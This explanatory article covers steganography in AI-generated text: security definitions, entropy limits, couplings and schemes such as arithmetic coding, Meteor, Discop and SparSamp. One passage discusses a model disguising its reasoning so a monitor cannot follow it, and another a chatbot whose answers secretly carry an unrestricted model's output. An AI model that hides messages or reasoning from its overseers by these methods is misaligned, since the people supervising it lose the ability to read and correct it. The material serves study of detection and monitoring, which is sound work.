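# Hidden messages in AI-generated text and images: how people can send them and how far they can be detected

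## Senders, receivers and observers

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that only the intended reader knows the message is there. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) retells Herodotus's story of an early case, in which a text hidden under the wax of a writing tablet warned the Greeks of Xerxes' plans. A person can now also have a language model write a restaurant review, or an image generator draw a landscape, that carries a secret message for whoever holds the key and looks ordinary to everyone else.

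### The prisoners' problem

Researchers usually introduce the subject with a story that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons presented in 1983 and published in 1984. Two accomplices in widely separated prison cells may write to each other, but only through messengers who work for the warden. The warden reads every letter and passes on only those that he can fully understand and that look harmless. The prisoners accept these terms because they have no other way to plan an escape, so they must hide the plan in letters that look like small talk.

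The prisoner who writes is the sender, the one who reads is the receiver, and the warden is the observer. The prisoners also share a key, which is secret information that the warden lacks. Researchers assume that the warden knows the method, so the receiver's only advantage over him is the key. Anderson and Petitcolas take this assumption from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs stated it in 1883. It rules out tricks such as reading the first letter of every line, which work only until a warden thinks of trying them.

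*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement as three procedures. The first generates the key. The second takes the key, the secret message and the history of what the two parties have already sent each other, and produces an innocent-looking text. The third recovers the message from the key, the text and the history. An ordinary text with no hidden message is called a cover text, and one that carries a message is called a stegotext. The warden has to decide whether each letter is a cover text or a stegotext, a task known as steganalysis. Formal definitions of security measure how much better he can do than guessing.

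According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons used the prison story as a cover because he wanted academics to work on a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union hoped to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location, and each host country needed to be sure that the reports carried nothing else. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the smallest possible case of cheating. Suppose every permitted report has two valid encrypted forms, and both decrypt to the same text under the host's key. The host decrypts whichever form arrives, finds the report it expected, and lets it through. The receiver also checks which form the sender used, and so learns one extra bit, a yes or a no. The host cannot find that bit in the decrypted report, because it lies in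 the sender's choice between two equally acceptable forms. A language model offers a choice of that kind at nearly every word.

A passive observer only inspects messages, while an active observer also alters them. Anderson and Petitcolas mention twentieth-century postal censors who shifted the hands of watches in shipments and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?", presumably because the exact word carried a hidden meaning. Simmons's warden is also an active observer, since he agreed to carry the letters partly in the hope of slipping in a forgery.

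### Encryption, watermarks and covert channels

An encrypted email hides what a message says but not that it exists, so it is not steganography. The observer sees who wrote to whom, and when, and a block of characters that look random. Knowing that there is a message is often all he needs. Anderson and Petitcolas point out that enciphered traffic between a soldier and a hostile government is damaging whatever it contains. A repressive state can also block what it cannot read. A careful sender uses both techniques, encrypting the message first and then hiding the encrypted version, so that an observer who guesses the hiding place still finds only noise.

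A photograph with an invisible mark is harder to classify, because watermarks and hidden messages rely on many of the same techniques. A picture agency, or the company behind an image generator, may embed a pattern that its own software can recognise later. This pattern is a watermark, which shows where the picture came from, and the owner can announce it publicly without losing anything. Anderson and Petitcolas distinguish the two by what counts as a successful attack. The warden succeeds as soon as he notices that a letter carries something hidden. Noticing a copyright mark doesn't help an attacker, who has to make it useless, either by removing it or by adding so many others that a court cannot tell which is genuine. A watermark's designer can therefore accept statistical traces in return for a tougher mark, which a prisoner cannot do.

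Text can carry marks of origin too. The story goes that Margaret Thatcher was so irritated by leaks of cabinet papers in the 1980s that she had word processors programmed to encode each user's identity in the spacing between words.

Someone could write a hotel review and choose its words so that they spell out a message to a friend. The website invites reviews and anyone may read them, so nothing about the traffic is unusual. Only the friend knows that the review contains a message, which makes this steganography in the full sense. Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, used a language model to hide a passage accusing Julius Caesar of tyranny in two other texts, a recipe for roast boar with mint sauce and a speech praising Caesar. Anyone with the key can recover the accusation word for word from either text. The recipe contains a nonsense phrase,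 "garlic herb crêotes", but is still recognisable as a recipe.

The review also differs from what computer scientists call a covert channel, although people often use the terms loosely. The phrase comes from *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which considers how a program that handles a customer's confidential data might leak it to the program's owner. The program could vary how hard it works the machine while a second program watches the slowdowns. Lampson kept the name "covert" for channels like this, "not intended for information transfer at all". A stegotext is much more like the customer's bill, which Lampson classed separately as a legitimate channel that the program could misuse by encoding data in the amount.

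Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, distinguishes covert channels from information hiding by what communication is allowed. A covert channel links processes that may not communicate at all, whereas information hiding links parties who may talk, but only on approved subjects. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a covert channel more broadly than Lampson did, as any "unintended or unauthorized intra-system channel" by which two cooperating parties break a system's security policy without exceeding their access rights. Simmons also called his own scheme "covert". The distinction still holds, even though the terms are used loosely. If the friend ignored the review's wording and took the message from the minute at which it appeared, that would be close to what Lampson had in mind.

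### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. It works in tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) uses several models, including a small open-weight one, meaning that anyone can download its files and run it privately. That model's vocabulary holds 100,278 tokens, and the tokens in ordinary web text average about 4.8 characters. Generation starts from a prompt, the text that the user supplies. The model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the model runs again on the text with that token added. A short review takes a few hundred draws.

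Imagine a model that has got as far as "The room was" and, to keep the arithmetic small, has only four candidates left.

| Next token | Probability | Information if drawn (bits) | Probability × information |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.50 | 1 | 0.500 |
| quiet | 0.25 | 2 | 0.500 |
| small | 0.125 | 3 | 0.375 |
| bright | 0.125 | 3 | 0.375 |
| **Entropy** | | | **1.75** |

The third column is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, so rarer words have larger values. The sum of the last column is the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which measures the average uncertainty of the draw. Here it is 1.75 bits, about the same as for a choice among 3.4 equally likely words.

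A sender can use this draw to hide a message, because a reader who sees "quiet" cannot tell whether it was chosen by chance or by secret bits. The 1.75 bits are the most that the draw can carry on average if the four words are to keep their natural frequencies. A sender could fit in 2 bits each time by treating the four words as equally likely, but "small" and "bright" would then appear twice as often as they should, and an observer with enough reviews to count could notice. A text's capacity is the number of hidden bits it carries, usually given per token.

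Entropy varies widely from one word to the next. Norelli and Bronstein note that "Britain was invaded twice by Gaius Julius" has really only one continuation, and the model they used gives "Caesar" a probability above 95%. If the remaining 5% all went to one other word, the entropy at that point would be about 0.29 bits. A sender who chose that other word would write something visibly wrong.

Around 1950, Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next letter of a text. Scheibner and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models and found that poems are much harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia articles. A poem should therefore have room for a longer hidden message than an encyclopedia entry of the same length. They also found that a growing share of tokens becomes almost certain as the preceding text gets longer.

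A chat assistant leaves less room for a hidden message than the raw model it was built from, because the further training that turns a model into an assistant, often called alignment tuning, makes its answers more uniform. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this effect as the effective number of plausible next tokens, which is entropy expressed as a count of options. On open-weight models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, tuning cut that number by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an output, it could fall from 12 to 1.2, or from about 3.6 bits per token to about 0.26. A 100-bit secret would fit into 28 tokens at the higher rate but need around 380 at the lower. The gap is that wide only in the opening words, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, but the direction of the effect is clear enough.

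### Changing a text and generating one

Before language models could write passable prose, a sender usually altered an existing text. Yan and colleagues sort these methods into families. The crudest change only the formatting, using extra spaces, invisible zero-width characters, or letters that look identical on screen but have different computer codes. Others swap words for synonyms, or British spellings for American ones, and the most ambitious paraphrase whole sentences.

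All of these methods can hide only a little data. Only some words in a sentence have a substitute that fits the context, and a choice between two synonyms carries at most one bit. Paraphrase best preserves meaning and naturalness, but a whole sentence may offer only one choice. Copying and pasting the text or converting the file can also erase formatting tricks, and simple statistics on spacing or punctuation can expose them.

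A sender who alters a published article is also vulnerable because an observer may find the original and see every change by comparing the two.

Generation removes both problems, which is largely why it took over from about 2019. The sender no longer needs a text to alter, because the model writes a new one. The secret message guides the choice of tokens, so every token with any entropy can hide part of it. The observer also has no original to compare the text with, and instead compares it with the cover distribution, the probabilities with which ordinary texts occur in a given setting. Norelli and Bronstein therefore use "covertext" for a whole class of texts that the stegotext should resemble, whereas the older literature used the word for a particular document. Theorists could reason about the cover distribution exactly and prove methods secure, which they had not done for the older methods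 of alteration. Yan and colleagues count this move from rules of thumb to provable security among the main changes of the period.

The new approach has its own drawbacks. In the usual scheme, the receiver needs the key and the same model and prompt as the sender, and small differences between their computers can garble the message. Yan and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that the field still lacks ready-to-use software. Hardware is hardly an obstacle, though. Norelli and Bronstein's scheme hid or recovered a paragraph in seconds on a laptop, using a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters.

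### A person with a model, or a model on its own

The sender here is a person who has a message, chooses a receiver and uses a model as a tool. The person is still the sender when the model does the encoding, because the person decides to hide a message and what it will say. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three current models a message to hide, a rule for hiding it and an everyday question to answer. Under one simple rule, the first letters of successive sentences had to spell the message. Gemini 3.5 Flash placed every letter correctly in 374 of 400 texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 221 and GPT-5.4 mini in 210.

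The same test applies to a case that Norelli and Bronstein raise. A company could offer the public a chatbot whose harmless answers secretly contain the answers of an unrestricted one, which customers with the key could extract. The company would still be the sender, even though the two models would write all the text.

A model may also conceal information from the people who use or supervise it, for instance by disguising its reasoning so that a monitor cannot follow it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that the classical tests fail in this case because nobody has a reliable sample of innocent machine reasoning to compare with. Observers of human senders have an advantage in this one respect, because innocent hotel reviews are easy to collect. For models, Anwar and colleagues propose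 watching behaviour instead, and asking whether a text helps its suspected receiver more than it helps an equally capable reader without the code.

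## What it means for a hidden message to be undetectable

An observer who has collected a thousand hotel reviews with no hidden messages still has to judge whether the next one contains a message. His accuracy depends on how much the sender's texts differ from ordinary ones, how many of the sender's texts he reads, and how much computing power he has. Cryptographers make this precise with two definitions of security. Christian Cachin's 1998 definition allows the observer unlimited computing power, while a 2002 definition limits him to a realistic amount.

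### An observer with unlimited computing power

Cachin compared the cover distribution, P_C, with the distribution of the sender's stegotexts, P_S. He measured the gap between them by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy:

D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

The sum runs over every possible text x. The ratio compares how likely an ordinary writer is to produce x with how likely the sender is to produce it, and the formula averages the logarithm of that ratio over ordinary texts. If the two distributions are identical, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the divergence is 0. Cachin called a system with zero divergence perfectly secure.

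The divergence also sets a minimum on the observer's mistakes. If he never accuses an innocent writer, he must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of all stegotexts, which is half of them when D is 1 bit and all of them when D is 0. A faster computer doesn't help, because the limit depends only on the probabilities. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, note that if the distributions match exactly, no statistical test can reliably detect the message. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, add that human readers can't reliably detect it either.

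This guarantee holds even if the observer knows the method, the model and the whole cover distribution, but not the key. It applies only to a passive observer. An active observer who rewords every letter may destroy the message without learning that it was there.

### An observer with limited time

The second definition comes from *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002), which frames it as a game. The observer first draws as many ordinary messages as he likes from the channel. He then gets access to a sealed box containing either the sender's encoder or a source of ordinary messages of the same length. He can feed the box secret messages he chooses and study the output before guessing which one the box contains.

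The observer's advantage is the difference between the probability that he answers "encoder" when the box holds the encoder and the probability that he answers "encoder" when it does not. A system is secure up to ε if no observer has an advantage above ε within fixed limits on running time, number of queries and total query length. Yan and colleagues give the usual modern wording, which requires the advantage to be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the key's length.

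Hopper and colleagues showed that any method of spotting their hidden messages could be turned into an attack on the underlying cryptography, so the messages are safe as long as nobody can break that cryptography. An observer with unlimited time could do so by trying every key. In exchange for this conditional guarantee, the sender needs only a way to sample ordinary messages, not a table of their probabilities. Hopper and colleagues wanted this because many real channels have never been fully characterised. Their examples of a source are a human being and a video camera pointed at a complex scene.

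In practice, a system that satisfies Cachin's definition in theory usually provides only the conditional guarantee. The perfect version needs a random key as long as the message, and the sender can use it only once. Most people would rather remember a short key and use a standard cipher to stretch it, so the guarantee again depends on the cipher.

### Why small distortions add up

Suppose that at some point in a review a model would write "friendly" with probability 0.6 and "helpful" with probability 0.4. A sender could hide one bit there by writing "friendly" for 0 and "helpful" for 1. The sender has encrypted the message first, so its bits look like coin flips, and the two words now come up equally often. The divergence is

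0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029 bits.

The observer learns almost nothing from one such choice. But the probabilities of independent choices multiply, so their logarithms add, and 1,000 choices give a divergence of about 29 bits. The table shows what this means for an observer who knows the 60/40 odds, counts the words, and initially believes that half the writers are senders.

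| Choices seen | Divergence (bits) | "Friendly" expected from an ordinary writer | "Friendly" expected from the sender | Observer's best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 6 | 5 | 63% |
| 100 | 2.9 | 60 | 50 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 29 | 600 | 500 | 99.9% |

The gap between the expected counts grows in proportion to the number of choices, while chance fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number. After 1,000 choices, the gap is 100 words, and chance typically moves the count by about 16.

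A real observer won't see a choice between the same two words a thousand times, but he can combine the evidence from many different choices. If he has the model and the prompt, he can calculate how much likelier each token was under ordinary sampling than under the suspected scheme, and add up the logarithms of those ratios. The divergences still add when each choice depends on the words before it, as long as he calculates each one given the text so far. Without the prompt, his estimates are rougher and he needs more text. An observer who collects one reviewer's reviews will soon have thousands of choices to work with.

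An observer who sees enough choices can detect any fixed distortion, however slight, but a smaller distortion takes longer to detect. If the sender halves the shift in the odds, from 60/40 to 55/45, the divergence per choice falls to about a quarter of its earlier value, or 0.0073 bits. The observer then needs about four times as many choices to be equally sure.

The sender also gains very little by taking the risk. A 60/40 choice has an entropy of 0.971 bits, so encoding a whole bit in it gains 0.029 bits. This gain equals the divergence, as it always does when a sender replaces the natural odds with equal ones. Over 1,000 choices, the sender gains 29 bits over the natural limit, which is less than four characters of plain text.

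A scheme that distorts the model's choices is far easier to detect where the model strongly favours one word. Norelli and Bronstein's method picks each word by its rank in the model's list of candidates, and takes the ranks from the hidden text. In an article they analysed, the method used the top-ranked word only about 40% of the time. After "Gaius Julius", the model gives "Caesar" a probability of at least 95%. A scheme that picks the top word 40% of the time has a divergence of about 1 bit there, even if all the other words are counted as one. That single word gives the observer about as much evidence as 35 of the 60/40 choices.

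### Couplings

The sender can avoid the distortion altogether by letting a word carry less than one bit. The table below gives the joint probabilities of the secret bit and the word.

| | "friendly" | "helpful" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret bit 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Secret bit 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

If the bit is 0, the sender writes "friendly". If it is 1, the sender chooses at random, writing "helpful" four times out of five and "friendly" otherwise. The bottom row contains the model's own odds, so an observer without the key sees exactly what the model would have produced. A receiver who sees "helpful" knows that the bit was 1. If the receiver sees "friendly", the odds are five to one that the bit was 0, and the sender uses later words to make clear which it was.

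Mathematicians call such a table a coupling. It lets two random outcomes depend on each other without changing the probabilities of either on its own. In steganography, the rows stand for encrypted messages and the columns for texts. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that an encoding procedure is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense if and only if it comes from a coupling, meaning that the sender picks the text in proportion to the probabilities in the message's row.

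Every perfectly secure scheme is a coupling. For any perfectly secure encoder, each cell of the table can be filled with the probability of the message times the probability that the encoder turns it into that text. Each row then adds up to the probability of its message. Each column adds up to the probability that the observer sees that text, which perfect security requires to equal the text's probability in the cover distribution. The table is therefore a coupling. Conversely, if the sender starts from a coupling, its column totals guarantee that the stegotexts follow the cover distribution.

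Security alone does not make a coupling useful. A table with 0.3 and 0.2 in both rows has the same totals and is just as secure, but it carries no message, because the word no longer depends on the bit. The information that the text gives the receiver is

I = H(message) + H(text) − H(message, text),

where H is entropy and the last term is the entropy of the whole table. The totals fix the first two terms. The sender therefore transmits most by choosing the table with the lowest entropy, known as the minimum entropy coupling, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that no other perfectly secure procedure carries as much. The table above is a minimum entropy coupling. It carries 1 + 0.971 − 1.361 = 0.61 bits, and the useless one carries none. A sender who couples each word with a longer block of secret bits can get closer to the limit of 0.971.

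Longer blocks take more computing. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used blocks of up to 20 bits in tests with GPT-2 (a language model from 2019), a speech model and an image model. At 20 bits, the coupling took about ten times as long as running the model. Finding the exact minimum is also an NP-hard problem, which makes it impractical for large tables. Sokota, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions*, report that fast approximations can come within about 0.53 bits of it. The approximation reduces capacity but doesn't weaken security, because the totals stay exact. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) still counts the lost capacity as a weakness, and the loss does matter where a word can carry only a bit or two. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) adds that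 the method makes some decoding errors and runs slowly over a full vocabulary.

The experiments supported the security result. The measured divergence was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while that of three earlier methods was many orders of magnitude larger. Researchers nevertheless call both kinds of method "provably secure". Yan and colleagues compare six methods with that label. The two oldest, from 2021, change the model's probabilities slightly, while the other four are distribution-preserving, meaning they leave the probabilities exactly as they were.

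### From "provably secure" to "undetectable"

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that, within Cachin's model, statistical steganalysis may now have little value. It is tempting to drop the qualification and conclude that nobody can detect such messages at all. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The key is secret.
2. The sender samples exactly as the method prescribes.
3. The observer sees only the text.
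4. The cover distribution, against which the observer judges the text, is the model's own output.
5. Nobody finds it odd that this person sends machine-written text.

Of the assumptions behind undetectability, cryptographers understand the secrecy of the key best. Sender and receiver normally have to agree on a key beforehand, out of the observer's sight. In *Public-Key Steganography*, von Ahn and Hopper showed that two people who have never exchanged a secret can manage without a shared key, but only with conditional security. An observer can get a key from an informer or a seized phone. In Norelli and Bronstein's method, the key is a prompt in ordinary language, with about 100,000 possibilities for each token. An attacker could narrow the search by trying only prompts that fit the visible text, so Norelli and Bronstein suggest adding a random string. They also show that a sender under pressure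 to reveal the key could hand over a false prompt that decodes to a different, harmless message.

Exact sampling is difficult in practice. Hopper and colleagues warn that their proof assumes a source that can make independent draws and start again from any point, which a human source may not be able to do. A language model can, but the stegotext may still differ from the model's normal output in other ways. Yan and colleagues note that in current experiments the text usually stops as soon as the message is complete, sometimes in an obviously unnatural place. A review that breaks off mid-sentence can follow the model's probabilities perfectly at every token and still look abnormal, because ordinary reviews have endings. The sampling settings also matter. In one test, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues let GPT-2 choose only among its 40 most likely tokens, so the stegotexts matched GPT-2 with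 that restriction. An observer used to unrestricted output could notice that rarer words never appear.

The assumption that the observer sees only the text fails in most real investigations. The observer may also see when messages arrive, and Hopper and colleagues included time stamps in their definition of a channel partly because timing can give a sender away. He may also look at the sender's devices. The University of Oxford's announcement of the coupling result, reproduced in Oxford Sparks' *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications*, warned that someone could find a steganography app on the user's phone. Yan and colleagues also point out that updating the shared prompt for each message opens another channel that the sender and receiver have to protect. Finally, an observer can check a text's claims against the facts, and a review that praises the breakfast at a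 hotel that serves none can attract attention without any statistical analysis.

### Which texts count as ordinary

The most basic disagreement is about the cover distribution, the distribution of ordinary text from which divergence is measured. The proofs for language models use what the same model would have written without a hidden message. But an observer reading a person's letters is more likely to compare them with that person's other letters.

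In the earlier example, suppose the person who signs the reviews would naturally write "friendly" 75% of the time, while the model writes it 60% of the time. A perfect scheme reproduces the model's 60/40 odds, so its divergence from the model is zero. But its divergence from the person is about 0.072 bits per choice, more than twice the crude 50/50 scheme's divergence from the model. No coupling can fix this, because the error is in the column totals the sender started from.

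Cachin told Quanta Magazine, in an article that Scientific American reprinted as *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media*, that a perfect simulation of human-generated text is "not feasible". Jessica Fridrich, who studies hidden data in digital media at Binghamton University, said of such media that "you will never have that real model". Secure steganography still needs a model or a substitute for one. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that perfectly secure systems need some assumptions about where cover texts come from. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford showed, in the later journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography*, that secure steganography requires the ability to sample from the channel.

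Yan and colleagues list "unrealistic security evaluations" among the field's open problems for the same reason. Provably secure methods minimise the divergence from text that a language model generates, but this alone does not make a message inconspicuous to people. They say researchers should treat such measurements only as approximations, used because nobody has access to the true distribution. Most of the studies they survey also did not ask people to judge the stegotexts.

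Norelli and Bronstein go further and decline to model their method formally at all. They argue that formal models rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as being able to state exactly how plausible any possible text is. Generative AI has brought these assumptions closer to reality, but nobody can put a limit on how wrong a model's predictions may be, so a proof built on them would be "a palace on the sand". They instead discuss how plausible their texts look. This is candid, but they partly had no choice, because the "Caesar" example shows that their scheme would fail Cachin's test even with the model itself as the standard. Their criticism applies to claims about human writing, but not to the narrower theorem, which is true of any distribution that the sender can sample exactly.

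Schroeder de Witt and colleagues concede most of this. They say that assuming full access to the cover distribution is often unrealistic, and that what people normally write changes over time and with context. They add that these changes also make the observer's task harder, because the observer has no better description of normal writing than the sender does.

A stronger defense of the guarantee is that ordinary correspondence now contains a great deal of AI-written text, so the sender no longer has to imitate a human writer, only to look like someone who had a chatbot write the email. Sokota made an early version of this argument to Quanta, saying that as people come to use AI models routinely, they gain more places to hide information. Fridrich partly agreed. "Everything depends on what will be typical," she said. In her view, the scheme guarantees nothing where people don't use machine-generated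 content, but its potential grows as such content spreads.

If a scheme has zero divergence from the model, an observer who knows that a model wrote a text can't learn from reading it whether it hides a message. Suppose he is certain that a model wrote a letter, and believes that one machine-written letter in a thousand hides a message. If the sender used a perfect scheme, his estimate is still one in a thousand after he reads the letter. That is excellent protection on a site where chatbots write half the reviews. It would be almost no protection in Simmons's prison, because a warden who had never seen a machine-written letter could stop the first one simply because a machine wrote it.

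Even on the review site, the sender has to match the kind of AI text that other people post. Most current methods need both parties to run the same model, so the sender will usually use an open-weight one. If most other reviewers post hand-edited answers from a commercial assistant, an unedited review from a small open-weight model may stand out. The coupling theorem guarantees only that it stands out no more than an innocent review from the same model with the same settings.

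## How a language model can carry a secret in ordinary text

The coupling theorem defines what a perfectly secure sender has to achieve, but nobody could write out the table for a whole hotel review. With 100,000 candidate tokens at each of 200 positions, it would need a column for each of 10^1000 possible texts. Practical schemes therefore work one token at a time. Nearly all of them use an encrypted message in place of the random numbers that software normally uses to draw each token from the model's list. This works because an encrypted message looks like a string of random numbers.

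### Secret bits in place of random numbers

After "The room was", the model's four candidate words all have probabilities that are powers of one half, which makes this the easiest example to follow. The sender gives each candidate a code, with shorter codes for likelier words.

| Next token | Probability | Code | Chance that random bits begin with this code |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
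| quiet | 1/4 | 10 | 1/4 |
| small | 1/8 | 110 | 1/8 |
| bright | 1/8 | 111 | 1/8 |

The sender goes through the encrypted message from left to right and, at each step, writes the word whose code comes next. Suppose for simplicity that the same four candidates came up at every step. A message beginning 1001110 would split into 10, 0, 111 and 0, and produce "quiet", "clean", "bright" and "clean". It can split in only one way, because no code is the beginning of another. In real text the candidates change at every step, so the receiver runs the same model on the same text to work out the codes at each point, then looks up the code of the word that the sender chose.

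An observer without the key sees nothing unusual. Encrypted bits behave like coin flips, so the next bit is 0 half the time, and the sender writes "clean". The next two bits are 1 and then 0 a quarter of the time, and the sender writes "quiet". The model would have chosen each word equally often. This match depends on encrypting the message first, because every unaccented English letter begins with a 0 in the usual 8-bit encoding, and unencrypted bits would create a pattern in the choice of words.

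The average code length is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits, which equals the entropy, so the scheme uses all the available capacity. At that rate, a 128-bit message, enough for 16 characters of plain text, takes about 73 tokens, or a short paragraph.

This method distorts a real model's probabilities. Random bits match a code of one, two or three digits with a probability of 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, and no code gives a word a probability of 0.6 or 0.95. For example, "Caesar" should follow "Gaius Julius" 95% of the time, but even with the shortest possible code, a single bit, it appears only 50% of the time. The resulting divergence is about 0.71 bits.

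### From whole bits to fractions of a bit

The first neural schemes had this distortion. In 2017 Tina Fang and two colleagues split the vocabulary at random into equal numbers of bins, labelled each bin with a string of bits, and had the model write the most likely word in whichever bin the message selected. With four bins, every word hides two bits however predictable it is, and three out of four messages rule out "Caesar". In 2019 Zhongliang Yang and colleagues built a new code at each step using Huffman's method, a standard compression technique that gives more likely words shorter codes, as in the toy example. Each code is still a whole number of bits long, so the method still distorts the model's probabilities. Ruiyi Yan and Yugo Murawaki give an example in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, where the model is almost certain that the next token is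 "coli", as in the bacterium, but the Huffman code reduces its chance of being chosen to one in two.

Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019), in *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, pointed out that these schemes aimed to fool human readers but left statistical patterns that a machine could find. They replaced the codes with arithmetic coding, a compression technique from the 1970s, which they ran backwards to turn bits into text. The sender puts a point in front of the encrypted message and reads it as a binary fraction. In an example from *Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding* (2020), the bits 101 stand for 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.625. Each candidate for the next word gets a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, and the sender writes the word whose stretch contains the number. The sender then divides that stretch among the candidates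 for the following word in the same way, and continues word by word.

Here is how a message starting 101 might continue "The staff were", with made-up probabilities:

| Candidates | Word chosen | What the receiver learns about the number |
|---|---|---|
| friendly 0.6, helpful 0.4 | helpful | It lies between 0.6 and 1 |
| and 0.7, but 0.3 | and | It lies between 0.6 and 0.88 |
| very 0.5, always 0.5 | very | It lies between 0.6 and 0.74 |

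The receiver learns from "Helpful" that the first bit is 1, because every binary fraction from one half upwards begins with 1. "And" narrows the range without determining the next bit, and a word can carry a fraction of a bit in this way. After "very", the whole range lies below 0.75, so the second bit must be 0. "Caesar", with a probability of 0.95, would barely narrow the range, and a random number would fall in its part of the range 95% of the time.

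Ziegler and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 with no restrictions on its choices and measured a divergence of less than a ten-millionth of a bit. They also found that text closely matching the model's normal output was not always convincing. The divergence was lowest at about 4 hidden bits per word, but people judged the sentences as plausible as human ones only at about 1 bit per word, when the model was limited to safer wording. This was partly because GPT-2's ordinary output often failed to convince people too.

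Arithmetic coding has a small flaw because computers can store only so many digits. As the range narrows, fewer digits remain for dividing it, so the software rounds each word's share more coarsely. In tests on GPT-2, Yan and Murawaki measured an average divergence of about 0.002 bits per token for arithmetic coding, far above the 2019 figure, although the two teams used different implementations. At that rate, a 1,000-token text would give an observer with the model and the prompt about 2 bits of evidence. One early response, the self-adjusting version from 2020, trimmed the list of candidate words at each step to keep the divergence under a chosen limit.

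### Making the match exact

In arithmetic coding, the same few encrypted bits can influence several words in a row. Gabriel Kaptchuk and colleagues, who published a scheme called Meteor in 2021, feared that reusing this randomness would leave a trace. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025) disagree in *SparSamp*, because arithmetic coding rescales the range after each word. In exact arithmetic they seem to be right. A random number that has landed in one part of the range is equally likely to be anywhere within that part, so the next choice is as random as the first. Yan and Murawaki nevertheless side with Kaptchuk and designed their own method to avoid the reuse.

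Meteor encodes each word separately and scrambles the remaining message bits again before each one. In the 60/40 example, "helpful" covers the numbers from 0.6 to 1, which all begin with a 1 in binary, so the receiver learns one bit. "Friendly" covers the numbers from 0 to 0.6, which can begin with either digit, so the receiver learns nothing and the sender tries the same bits again at the next word. Each choice carries 0.4 bits on average, out of an available 0.971. Reordering the candidates recovers some of the loss but takes much longer. Meteor also truncates the probabilities, and Yan and Murawaki measured an average divergence of about 0.04 bits per token, about twenty times that of plain arithmetic coding.

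A scheme called adaptive dynamic grouping, also from 2021, sorts the candidates into groups with roughly equal total probability. The message determines the group, and ordinary random sampling picks a word within it. In the toy example, "clean" would form one group and the other three words a second, so the sender would hide exactly one bit without distortion. Real vocabularies rarely divide so evenly, and any imbalance shifts the words' odds of being chosen.

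Distribution-preserving methods followed in 2023. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues turned their coupling theorem into a working scheme called iMEC. It couples each new word with a whole block of message bits until the receiver can tell which block was sent. That year, Jinyang Ding and colleagues also published Discop, which uses random numbers that sender and receiver both generate from the key.

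Suppose Discop assigns "friendly" to the numbers from 0 to 0.6 and "helpful" to the rest, up to 1, and the sender and receiver share the random number 0.3. To send a 0, the sender uses 0.3 and writes "friendly". To send a 1, the sender adds 0.5, wrapping around to 0 after 1, and gets 0.8, so writes "helpful". The receiver knows the shared number and can tell from the word which bit was sent. Both positions are equally random, so the words keep their 60/40 odds. But if the shared number is 0.05, adding 0.5 gives 0.55, which is also "friendly". The receiver could not tell a 0 from a 1, so the sender hides nothing there.

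In this example the sender can hide a bit 80% of the time, an average of 0.8 bits. At "Caesar" the average falls to 0.1 bits, about a third of the entropy. More positions on the line allow more bits per word but also cause more collisions, and *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* notes that the overlap severely restricts the rate. Ding and colleagues reduced the loss by splitting each word choice into a series of two-way choices, which takes more computation.

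SparSamp, from 2025, allows several messages to lead to the same word and uses later words to tell them apart. For a block of two bits, the sender places the four possible messages a quarter of a turn apart, say at 0.05, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.80. If the real message is the one at 0.80, the sender writes "helpful" and the receiver has both bits at once. If it is any of the other three, the sender writes "friendly", which rules out only the message at 0.80. For the next word, sender and receiver space the remaining three messages a third of a turn apart, and they continue until one is left. Likely words rule out few messages and unlikely words rule out many, so the text carries the secret at close to the rate that the entropy allows.

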